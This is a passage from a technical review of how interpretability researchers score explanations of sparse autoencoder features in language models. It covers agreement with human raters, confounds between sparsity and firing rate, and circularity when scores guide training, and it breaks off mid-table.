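| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model |
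| Stability | The ICC, the overlap between lists of top features, or both |

Van der Ben and colleagues also recommend a stability check, which means repeating the evaluation with one factor changed, preferably the draw because varying it takes the fewest resources. Scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. They present this as a minimum condition for comparing papers, and passing it doesn't show that the scores are valid.

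These thresholds suit selecting individual features better than comparing dictionaries, since an average over 1,000 features can be precise enough even when the ICC is below 0.5. The standard deviation of the average over repeated runs, as in Chanin's audit, is more useful for comparing dictionaries. The checklist also leaves out the scorer, the type of negative passages and the number of features scored, all of which can change the result or its precision. For comparisons between similar SAE designs, researchers should add the number of times they trained each one, because rescoring a single trained SAE can't show whether its advantage would persist after retraining.

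## How far the scores agree with human raters

Rescoring and retraining show whether a score is stable, but a stable score can still differ from what people find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, treat human evaluation as the gold standard and accept a language model's judgements only if they correlate strongly with human ones. Researchers have tested this agreement by checking whether people prefer higher-scoring explanations, whether people and models find the same features interpretable, and whether human-written explanations score well. People and models largely agree on which features have a recognisable pattern, but they agree less on what makes a good explanation.

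### Whether people prefer higher-scoring explanations

In Bills and colleagues' check for steganography, contractors preferred higher-scoring explanations. The contractors hadn't developed the method, so they had less reason than the researchers to favour it.

A preference shows only that one explanation is better than another, and both may be poor. Huang and colleagues later found that explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8 covered only half of the strings on which the neurons fired. Preferences between explanations of the same neuron also don't help compare two dictionaries, because each dictionary has different features to explain.

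Atkinson and Feucht report that larger models made better simulators, but that none had reached human performance when people evaluated them. A correct explanation could therefore score lower when a model makes the predictions than when a person does.

Newer scorers need their own checks. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained a small Llama model to simulate neurons. They warn that the simulator could learn links between descriptions and activations that people can't follow, which would raise the scores of descriptions that are less clear to people. They suggest training simulators on the activations a person would predict from each description.

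Liu and colleagues compared another kind of score with human ratings in 2026. Their agent describes how the text that activates a feature relates to the text that the feature promotes, and a language model rates the description from 1 to 5 after reading the evidence. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 of these descriptions without seeing the model's ratings or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's, and they agreed with its pass-or-fail decision on 38 and 37 of the 40. This is good evidence that a language model can judge an explanation when it is given the evidence. Detection, fuzzing and simulation are harder, because the scorer has to make predictions from the explanation alone.

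### Human ratings of features and neurons

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement. They had one team member rate features and neurons from a one-layer model without knowing which were which. The rubric covered how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens the feature promotes.

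To avoid judging only the strongest activations, Bricken and colleagues divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals. The annotator separately rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score for feature intervals was 12, and they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

The automated scores also favoured features. Claude, Anthropic's language model, explained each feature or neuron and then predicted its activation on 540 tokens, half of them from passages chosen to cover the whole activation range. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In a separate test, Claude used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with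 50% for guessing.

These results show that people and models agree about a large difference between two groups of units, but not that they agree about individual features or the difference between two similar SAEs. The sample left out about 11% of the dictionary's features, those that fired on fewer than one in a million examples or never fired, and the ratings reflect one person's judgement.

### Intruder detection

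Paulo and Belrose compared people and models feature by feature. They object to the usual scores because they rest on the assumption that a meaningful feature must have a short description in words. In their view, a feature is interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp what it responds to and so tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

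The test, *intruder detection*, uses no explanation. It adapts an older test of topic models, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. The rater sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four of them activate the feature, and brackets mark the active tokens. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and its brackets are on random tokens. The rater tries to pick out the intruder, and the feature's score is the share of correct answers, which would be 20% by guessing.

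The four active passages all come from the same tenth of the activation range, so researchers can check whether a feature is as recognisable when it fires weakly as when it fires strongly.

Paulo and Belrose did the human part of the test themselves, on 56 features from four SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They saw 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features, in random order so that few consecutive sets came from the same feature. Their average accuracy was 65%. If they guessed whenever they missed the pattern, they found it in about 56% of the sets. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

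On the same test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy across features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human results. Most features were more interpretable to people than to Claude. Paulo and Belrose welcome this difference because it suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns people can't see.

The choice of model matters less than for some other scores, if the model is capable enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results correlated with the human results at 0.83, and Llama 3.1 70B's at 0.77. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was only 0.64, and its average accuracy of 27% was barely above chance. Two people who rated 40 features had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, but they saw only three to five sets per feature.

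### Strong and weak activations

People were right 78% of the time on the highest deciles, compared with 65% overall. Accuracy was up to 20 points higher on the strongest activations than on the weakest, but even the weakest were clearly above chance. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% in the lower deciles. Bricken and colleagues also found that strong activations fitted their interpretations better than weak ones. They suggest that a feature may point in a slightly wrong direction, which would make its weak activations inconsistent.

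Paulo and Belrose also changed the test so that all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature were simply on or off and had a single meaning, its strong and weak activations would look alike and accuracy would be about 20%. If it measured the degree of something, an intruder from a distant decile would be easy to spot, whether it activated the feature more or less strongly than the other passages.

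The results fitted neither description. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest passages 51% of the time, but a strong intruder among weak passages only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is possibly because a strong activation looks like the clearest example of the pattern, so the model doesn't pick it as the intruder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features can't be both on-or-off and limited to one meaning. An explanation based only on the strongest passages would therefore miss something about many of them.

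### Which scores come closest to human accuracy

Paulo and Belrose also scored the same 56 features with fuzzing and detection, using F1, and with a faster method called *example embedding scoring*, in which a small model turns each passage into a vector and the score measures whether active passages lie closer to each other than to inactive ones. The table gives each method's correlation with human intruder accuracy, with intervals from the standard formula for a correlation across 56 features. The last column uses the correlation to estimate the chance that the higher-scoring of two random features also has the higher human accuracy, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve.

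| Method | Correlation with human accuracy | 95% interval | Chance of ordering two features correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 | 82% |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.81 | 74% |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.67 | 67% |
| Example embedding scoring | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.66 | 66% |

Detection orders two features correctly about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. This makes it a weak substitute for human judgement of a single feature, but it is still useful for averages over many. Fuzzing does better, probably because its brackets show which tokens matter, as they do in intruder detection. Paulo and Belrose attribute the poor result for embeddings partly to the brackets, which the embedding model is unlikely to understand.

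A difference in task could explain why Claude's intruder score agrees with the human raters more closely than fuzzing does, so the gap doesn't show that the explanations lose information. Claude and the human raters did the same task, while fuzzing and detection use an explanation and also require a different decision from the scorer. Researchers could separate the two causes by having people do fuzzing with the same explanations. The human results are also noisy, which lowers every correlation in the table. With 15 sets of passages and a true accuracy of 65%, a feature's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 12 points.

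Agreement with people also doesn't remove the bias toward single tokens. When a feature fires on one word, four of the five passages have that word in brackets, and both people and models will spot the intruder immediately. The "Stark" feature that Heap and colleagues found in a randomised model would probably pass. Intruders usually come from unrelated text, so a feature can pass without having precise limits. A high score shows that people can see a pattern, which may be trivial.

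### Explanations written by people

If a score measures how well an explanation conveys a feature's meaning, careful explanations by experts should score well. Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but several later studies found the reverse. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early case in which GPT-3's explanations of BERT units scored higher than human ones.

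Choi and colleagues at Transluce made the most careful comparison. Four experts wrote descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the one whose descriptions consistently scored higher, a member of the team, then described 100 random neurons. This annotator saw the same strongly activating passages as the automated explainer, and could check each description's score and revise the description. The annotator spent six hours on the task and wrote about three descriptions per neuron.

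The automated explainer wrote 25 descriptions per neuron. For both the annotator and the explainer, Choi and colleagues kept the description that scored best on one set of passages and measured its simulation score on another. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

The simulator was trained on descriptions much like the automated ones, which could have raised their scores. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training. Scores fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. The automated descriptions scored about 11% higher than the human ones with the first simulator and 12% higher with the second, so the training probably doesn't explain their lead.

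The number of attempts may help explain why the automated procedure's descriptions score higher than people's. For one neuron, five automated descriptions scored 0.86, 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01, and only the first included the fact that the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab" and "stab". The procedure keeps the best of 25 attempts, so it has many more chances to find such a pattern than a person whose best of three is kept. The result shows that the automated procedure is better at getting high scores, but not which descriptions people would find more useful.

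Human and automated scores were positively correlated across neurons, so people and models seem to find the same neurons difficult. This matches the results from intruder detection.

### Careful explanations with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne found a much larger gap when the human writers weren't trying to raise the score. They first examined explanations from delphi for 50 features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE. A good explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, be short, hold up against edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. By these criteria, 19 of the 50 explanations (38%) failed:

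- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was really about predicting the next token.
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for a pattern that a person described in 14.
- Two were wrong. One described "short substrings" when the feature fires on tokens that end in "u".

Experienced interpretability researchers then wrote their own explanations to meet the criteria. They used Neuronpedia to test prompts and see what happened when they amplified a feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent, a language model that could run similar tests, though it tended to optimize for the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated explanations and did all the scoring. The table gives the average scores for 27 features.

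| Source of the explanation | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Embedding (%) | Average (%) | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human researchers | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The human-written explanation named all three phrases and scored 59% on detection, while delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. EleutherAI has reported that language models and people write similar explanations of SAE features. These two were similar in content, but their scores were 38 points apart.

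Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the low scores to qualifications in the explanations. A feature's strongest activations often show a clean pattern, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier. An explanation that covers these needs extra conditions, which the scorer has trouble applying to a new passage. The human explanations were less than two points behind on embedding scores, which fits this account because those scores depend on whether an explanation resembles the active passages and don't require a model to apply it as a rule.

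Some of the penalty comes from what the tests measure. Detection tests only where a feature fires, so a correct description of the feature's effect scores low. For one feature, the human explanation was that it predicts a next token related to applications. That explanation scored 55% on detection, while delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. About 15% of the features were of this kind.

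Another human explanation, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection. A useless explanation would score about 50%, so this result suggests that the scorer consistently applied the wrong criterion. If the explanation is accurate, as Parkhamchuk and Payne found when they tested it by hand, then the scorer misinterpreted it.

### Scores by token concentration

Parkhamchuk and Payne also sorted the 27 features by *token concentration*, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The scores in the table are averages of the detection, fuzzing and embedding scores.

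| Token concentration | Features | Human (%) | Agent (%) | delphi (%) | Best of the three for each feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 76.7 |

The best available score falls from 91.6% to 76.7% as features spread over more tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that the SAE limits how high the score can go, because features that mix several meanings have no clean description. But the score would also fall if the features were good and the scorer had more difficulty with abstract explanations. The samples are also small, with only five features in each of three of the four groups.

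A ceiling of this kind also can't explain why the human explanations scored so badly. They scored about 20 points below delphi's on the most concentrated features, which are the easiest to describe cleanly, and 17 points below on the least concentrated. The low scores more likely come from how the scorer handles carefully worded explanations.

The contrast with Transluce's study supports this reading. The human annotator in that study could see the score and adjust the wording, and scored only slightly below the automated explainer, while the researchers in the later study wrote for accuracy and scored far below theirs. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies also differ in other ways, including the kind of unit and the test. The claim that the human explanations were better also rests on criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne chose themselves, and they report no blind comparison.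 Researchers could settle whether they were better by having people classify the same passages using each set of explanations.

### How reliable human judgement is

Human raters also make mistakes, and they can have the same biases as the models. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), who studied this with image classifiers in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that earlier studies mostly showed raters the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asked whether the explanation fits. Such ratings measure only recall, so an explanation that is far too broad can get a high rating. The annotator in Transluce's study also worked from the strongest activations, and most of the test passages were strongly activating.

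Oikarinen and colleagues instead asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to mark which images contain the concept in a neuron's explanation. They correlated these labels with the neuron's activations over their whole range. On five neurons with unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard", individual raters were wrong 13% of the time.

An error rate of 13% greatly lowers the correlation between a rater's labels and a neuron's activity when the concept is rare. Suppose that a neuron fires on one image in 1,000, always with the same strength, and that the explanation is perfect. A rater with this error rate will wrongly mark about 130 of every 1,000 images and will usually mark the one correct image too. The correlation would be only about 0.07.

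Labelling every image would also have cost about $600 per explanation with three raters. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost of their full study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 with two changes. They showed raters more of the images that mattered most for the correlation, and corrected for the uneven sampling afterwards. They also combined ratings with Bayes' rule, which takes into account how rare the concept is. If a concept has a prior probability of 1% and two raters both mark an image, the probability that the concept is present is

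0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

A simple majority vote would have counted the image as a certain positive.

The main study compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models. It also tested whether an automated score based on SigLIP, an image-and-text model, ranks the methods as people do. The table gives the average correlations for ResNet-50, one of the two image models.

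| Explanation method | Automated score | Human ratings, same prior for every image | Human ratings, prior from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.211 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.182 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.164 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.131 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods remained stable. On the vision transformer, the order was identical in all three columns. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place to second when the human ratings were used without SigLIP, though standard errors of about 0.01 leave the middle places uncertain. The last column agrees with the automated score partly because SigLIP contributes to both. Linear Explanations came first by every measure, so the automated score and the human ratings agreed on the best method.

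Linear Explanations was also the only one of the five designed to explain the whole activation range, and in this study it used a single concept per neuron. Covering weak activations therefore doesn't necessarily lower an explanation's score, at least for images. The penalty that Parkhamchuk and Payne observed may come from complicated wording more than from broad coverage.

According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the later conference version of the study, crowd raters may also favour simple descriptions over concepts that require specialist knowledge, and some comparisons may need expert raters. It also notes that the image labels used to estimate rater error contain mistakes and ambiguous cases. If crowd raters and language models both favour simple explanations, their agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate.

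Expert raters pose a different problem, because in most of the studies of language models they were also the researchers. Bricken and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Choi and colleagues all used members of their own teams, and at least one researcher helped with the ratings for the feature sensitivity check. Blinding reduces the risk of bias, but people who have looked at thousands of features may recognise patterns that an outsider would miss.

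## Whether sparser features score higher because they mean more

Lowering L0 makes features fire less often, and rare features can score higher for reasons unrelated to their meaning. A higher explanation score at lower L0 therefore may not support sparsity as a proxy, although researchers often treat it as support. They reason that when fewer features can fire on each token, each feature has to represent a single concept, which is easier to explain. If people and language models both favour simple descriptions, they may also agree that sparser dictionaries are better and both be wrong about why.

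### Two explanations for the same trend

The link between L0 and rarity is arithmetic. In a dictionary of n features, the average share of tokens on which a feature fires is

average firing rate = L0 / n

With 16,384 features, the average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens at an L0 of 50 and 5% at an L0 of 820. A random passage seldom contains anything that resembles the explanation of a rare feature, so the scorer can reject it easily. Lower L0 may also tie features more closely to single tokens, which would raise scores further, but this doesn't necessarily follow from the arithmetic.

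Suppose two features have the same fault: each fires on only half of the passages that contain the concept in its explanation, and the scorer accepts every passage with the concept. If the concept occurs in 40% of passages, a quarter of the inactive passages contain it, and the balanced accuracy is ½ (1 + 0.75), or about 0.88. If the concept occurs in 0.2% of passages, only about one inactive passage in 1,000 contains it, and the balanced accuracy is above 0.999. Both explanations have a precision of 0.5 in ordinary text.

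SAEBench's test, in which ten of the 14 passages are random, also depends on firing rate in another way. If the feature fires on a share q of random passages, a scorer that answers "no" to everything has an expected accuracy of

10(1 − q) / 14

The accuracy of always answering "no" falls from 0.71 for the rarest features to 0.50 for features that fire in 30% of passages. A scorer that answers "no" when unsure therefore scores higher on rare features, even if their explanations are useless. The effect could reverse at very high L0, because always answering "yes" would be correct for a feature that fires in every passage.

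The two explanations can be tested by comparing features from sparser and denser dictionaries that have equal firing rates and equal token concentration. If lower L0 makes features more meaningful, those from the sparser dictionary should still score higher. If rarity and token bias cause the whole trend, the difference in scores should disappear.

Matching features on firing rate can slightly understate the benefit of sparsity. When a feature that mixes two concepts splits into two purer ones, each new feature is more meaningful and also fires less often, so matching can remove some of the real gain. A score gap that remains after matching would therefore be stronger evidence for sparsity than a vanished gap would be against it.

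### Explanation scores at different levels of sparsity

Published comparisons mostly find that scores fall as L0 rises, but the size of the effect depends on the SAE design. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) used SAEBench's test on TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 32 and 128 active features per token, and the less sparse SAEs tended to score lower. A hierarchical SAE, trained to work at every level up to 128, scored almost the same at 32 and 128. Its features fire four times as often on average at 128, so more frequent firing doesn't necessarily lower the score. However, a few features may account for most of the extra firings.

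*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o rate 100 features per SAE from 1 to 5. TopK's average fell from above 4.0 at an L0 of 48 to about 3.7 at 72. The averages for Crosscoder and Route-SAE, which both draw on several layers, stayed at about 3.9 and above 4.4 respectively. The ratings involve no prediction test, so easy negatives can't explain TopK's decline, but GPT-4o may still prefer features tied to single words. The decline is also small for samples of this size, only about twice the standard error if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

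Rarity could also help explain why sparser and larger dictionaries tended to score higher in the wider sweep by Karvonen and colleagues. At a fixed L0, increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 features divides the average firing rate by about 16.

Two other SAEBench tests favoured an L0 above 400. One involves changing a single fact about an entity, and the other removes the features most relevant to one category and checks that classifiers for other categories still work. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in a few active features. These results are evidence against the assumption that lower L0 always gives better-separated features, but the tests measure the effects of editing features, not how well an explanation predicts a feature's activity.

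*CE-Bench* (2025) includes a sparsity penalty in its score because its early experiments showed a negative correlation between interpretability and a quantity it calls sparsity, apparently the number of active features. It adds this penalty to the sum of two other scores and chooses the penalty's size to match results from existing methods as closely as possible. A preference for sparse dictionaries in *CE-Bench* therefore can't independently confirm the same preference in the older scores.

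*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared ordinary SAEs with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve what the subject model computes later, using about 200 features from each dictionary in GPT-2 small. Pairs with similar L0 showed no difference in explanation score. The end-to-end SAEs scored higher in layers 2 and 6, apparently in pairs matched on how much they worsened the model's predictions. If L0 differed within those pairs, it may account for the gap, but the comparison can't show whether L0 affected scores through what the features mean or through how rarely they fire.

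### Weighting scores by firing frequency

An average over features counts a feature that fires once in a million tokens as much as one that fires on every second token. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, found that this choice can change which method wins. They wanted to remove the weak activations that often don't fit a feature's explanation, so they set every active feature to exactly 1:

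ŷ = W₂ Binarise[TopK(W₁x + b₁)] + b₂

Quirke and colleagues compared binary and continuous skip transcoders with the same number of active features per token, so a difference in L0 can't explain the results. They took 100 features from each of four layers and scored the explanations by F1, using 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones per feature. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary versions matched or beat the continuous ones on fuzzing at every layer and sparsity level, but they often did worse when the features were weighted by firing frequency.

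With fᵢ for a feature's firing rate and sᵢ for its score, a frequency-weighted average is

Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

The average score over firings, rather than over features, fell for the binary transcoders because some of their features fired very often without a recognisable pattern. In layer 9, the most frequent feature fired on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once carried by weak activations had moved into these frequent features.

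A single frequent feature can dominate the weighted average. If 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.3, the unweighted average is 0.89 but the weighted average is 0.40. The weighted average better describes what a researcher would find when reading the active features on ordinary tokens. It is also much noisier, because it depends heavily on whether the sample includes the frequent feature.

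The binary version won with or without weighting on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, though Quirke and colleagues trained each version only once.

| F1 on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Frequency weighting shrinks the binary version's lead on detection from 0.17 to 0.03 but increases its lead on fuzzing. The results therefore don't support a general rule that it reverses the ranking.

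Weighting also doesn't equalize firing rates, because each dictionary keeps its own mix of rare and frequent features. It doesn't make the negatives harder either. One binary feature scored perfectly on both tests with an explanation about the verb "search" and its variants, but it didn't fire on some occurrences of those words in its own activating passages.

### Whether higher scores predict better steering

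If a higher explanation score reflects more useful features, the score should help predict success on tasks that don't involve reading explanations. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features. The SAEs covered three subject models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820.

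They ran SAEBench's explanation test on 1,000 features per SAE, then used 100 of them to steer the model's responses to ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure performance. A language model rated from 0 to 2 how well each response expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so high ratings on two of them can't make up for failing on the third.

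Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between explanation score and steering score was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.298 means the scores agree on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation varied widely when Wang and colleagues compared SAEs with similar L0.

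| L0 | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

The average correlation across the six levels was 0.17 (interval −0.03 to 0.36). Part of the overall correlation may therefore arise because L0 affects both scores, but the intervals are too wide to establish this. Each group also contains only 15 SAEs from three subject models, so differences between the models could create or hide a correlation.

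Wang and colleagues then selected features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328, still low out of a maximum of 2. The correlation between an SAE's explanation score and how much selection improved its steering score was −0.07, with an interval that included zero.

They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the most effective features. Their measurement doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because they correlated the explanation score with the percentage improvement instead of with the steering score after selection. An SAE that steers well before selection has a higher baseline, so it may show a smaller percentage improvement even if its selected features steer best.

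Quirke and colleagues compared scores with causal effects in a way that partly controls for firing frequency. They sorted all the features of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score and divided them into groups with roughly equal total numbers of firings. They then set each group to zero and measured how much the subject model's loss increased. Nearly all groups had the same effect, so over most of the range a higher score didn't indicate a more important feature. The exceptions were two groups with very high scores, which had larger effects.

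The two results show that researchers can't take a small rise in the explanation score as evidence of greater usefulness. They don't show that sparser features lack meaning, because a feature can describe text accurately and still steer poorly.

### What happens when L0 is too low

An SAE can't represent every concept separately when a token contains more concepts than the SAE has active features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on artificial activations built from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the correct features. At an L0 of 5, every SAE feature mixed in parts of others. At an L0 of 18, some features were mixed, but many were still correct.

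At the lower L0, the incorrect dictionary was better at its training task. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to five active features. Training therefore pushes the SAE away from the correct dictionary.

Their proof includes a case small enough to work through. Suppose that concept A occurs alone on 40% of tokens, A and B occur together with equal strength on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The concepts have perpendicular directions a and b of length 1, but only one feature may fire on each token. A feature that represents A correctly rebuilds A perfectly but misses B, giving an expected error of 0.4. The mixed direction

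(0.6a + 0.4b) / √0.52

has an error of 0.308 when A occurs alone and 0.077 when both occur. Its expected error is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077, or about 0.15.

An explanation score could easily miss this mistake. In the example, the mixed feature fires on exactly the tokens where A occurs, as the correct feature would, so the explanation "concept A" would be perfect on any test based only on whether the feature fires. If a simulator predicted the same strength for every occurrence of A, its predictions would correlate highly with both features, at 1 for the correct one and 0.87 for the mixed one, which fires more strongly when B is also present. In larger dictionaries, mixing could also change which tokens activate a feature, and scores might then fall further.

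Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the same problem in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, which should increase when many features share parts of the same concepts. The similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing performance peaked near that point. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

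SAEBench found that lower L0 often raises the explanation score on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a suitable L0 of 200 to 250. If their estimate is right, lowering L0 below that range may improve explanation scores while the features become more mixed. This is an inference, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't report explanation scores, the two studies used different SAEs, and similarity between directions is only an indirect sign of mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also consider their measure better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0 than at finding the best one.

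### Statistical independence and redundant features

Independence as a proxy can create a similar confound with rarity. Rare activity is one way to produce the non-Gaussian values that ICA looks for. For a unit that is either on or off and fires on a share p of tokens, the excess kurtosis is

(1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of zero. For a unit that is either on or off, the value is about 95 if it fires on 1% of tokens and about 995 if it fires on 0.1%, whatever the unit means. ICA components take continuous values, so their kurtosis won't track firing rate this exactly, but comparing their explanation scores with those of SAE features would still require matching the two groups on how often they are strongly active.

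Independence may also be the wrong target for language, because meaningful features can be statistically dependent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that negative correlations are common, since a passage about French poetry is unlikely to mention Harry Potter.

An independent feature that is hard to put into words, such as one that tracks position, would get a low explanation score. Redundant features would not lose points for redundancy, because each feature is scored separately. Suppose five features in a dictionary score 0.95 and another five score 0.65, for an average of 0.80. If each of the five better features splits into three narrower ones that also score 0.95, the average rises to 0.875, although the dictionary covers nothing new.

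Weighting by firing frequency removes the reward for this kind of splitting if the three parts together fire as often as the original feature, but it still rewards duplicates that fire on the same tokens. Researchers would need to measure redundancy separately to detect those duplicates.

### A comparison that could decide the question

To separate meaning from rarity, researchers could train dictionaries of the same size and design at several levels of L0, with several training runs at each level, and compare only features with similar firing rates and token entropy. Since firing rates within a dictionary vary by orders of magnitude, the rates in sparse and less sparse dictionaries should overlap somewhat.

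The test passages should include hard negatives. Researchers should also score shuffled explanations at each L0, because the score achievable without the right explanation may change with firing rate. Baseline SAEs, trained at each L0 on a subject model with random parameters, would show how much of the trend appears even when the model has learned nothing.

If matched features from the sparser dictionaries still score higher, by a wider margin than in both controls, that would support the claim that sparsity makes features more meaningful. If scores rise just as much with the random subject model, the rise can't be evidence that sparser SAEs find more of what the trained model has learned.

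Scoring enough features would be affordable. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.14, detecting a difference of 0.02 between two dictionaries' mean scores with 80% probability would take about 770 features from each. Six levels of L0 would require about 4,600 features, which would cost roughly $30 to score by fuzzing at Paulo and colleagues' prices. The two controls would bring the total to about $90. Harder negatives and repeated scoring would add to this, and training the SAEs would probably cost much more than the scoring.

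None of these studies ran the full comparison. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* matched pairs on L0 but not on the firing rates of individual features. Quirke and colleagues held L0 fixed and weighted by frequency, but used random negatives. Wang and colleagues compared SAEs within levels of L0, but also used random passages in the explanation test. Tian and colleagues adjusted for firing rate when they compared dictionaries of different sizes, but they measured feature sensitivity instead of explanation scores.

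## Circularity when the same scores guide training

Even a carefully matched comparison isn't a fair test if the dictionaries were chosen partly for their explanation scores. Suppose a team trains SAEs with several sparsity penalties and publishes the one with the highest explanation score. Another team then finds that this SAE scores well and counts this as evidence for sparsity. But the selection would have favoured a high score whatever proxy the first team had trained on. The same problem arises if the first team used the score to choose the architecture or which checkpoint (saved stage of training) to publish.

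Using the scores only for the final evaluation avoids this circularity. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* cites detection scores as evidence that its hierarchical loss is superior, which is fair as long as the scores weren't also used to design the loss.

A dictionary's average score s can be split into three parts:

s = m + b + e

Here m is how meaningful the features are, b is the effect of the scorer's lasting preferences, such as a preference for single-token features, and e is noise from the sample of features and passages. Choosing the dictionary with the highest s tends to raise all three. Scoring that dictionary again on a fresh sample removes the advantage in e, but the advantage in b remains until the scorer or the kind of test changes.

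The table orders four cases from the weakest circularity to the strongest.

| What the score influences | How it could mislead | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
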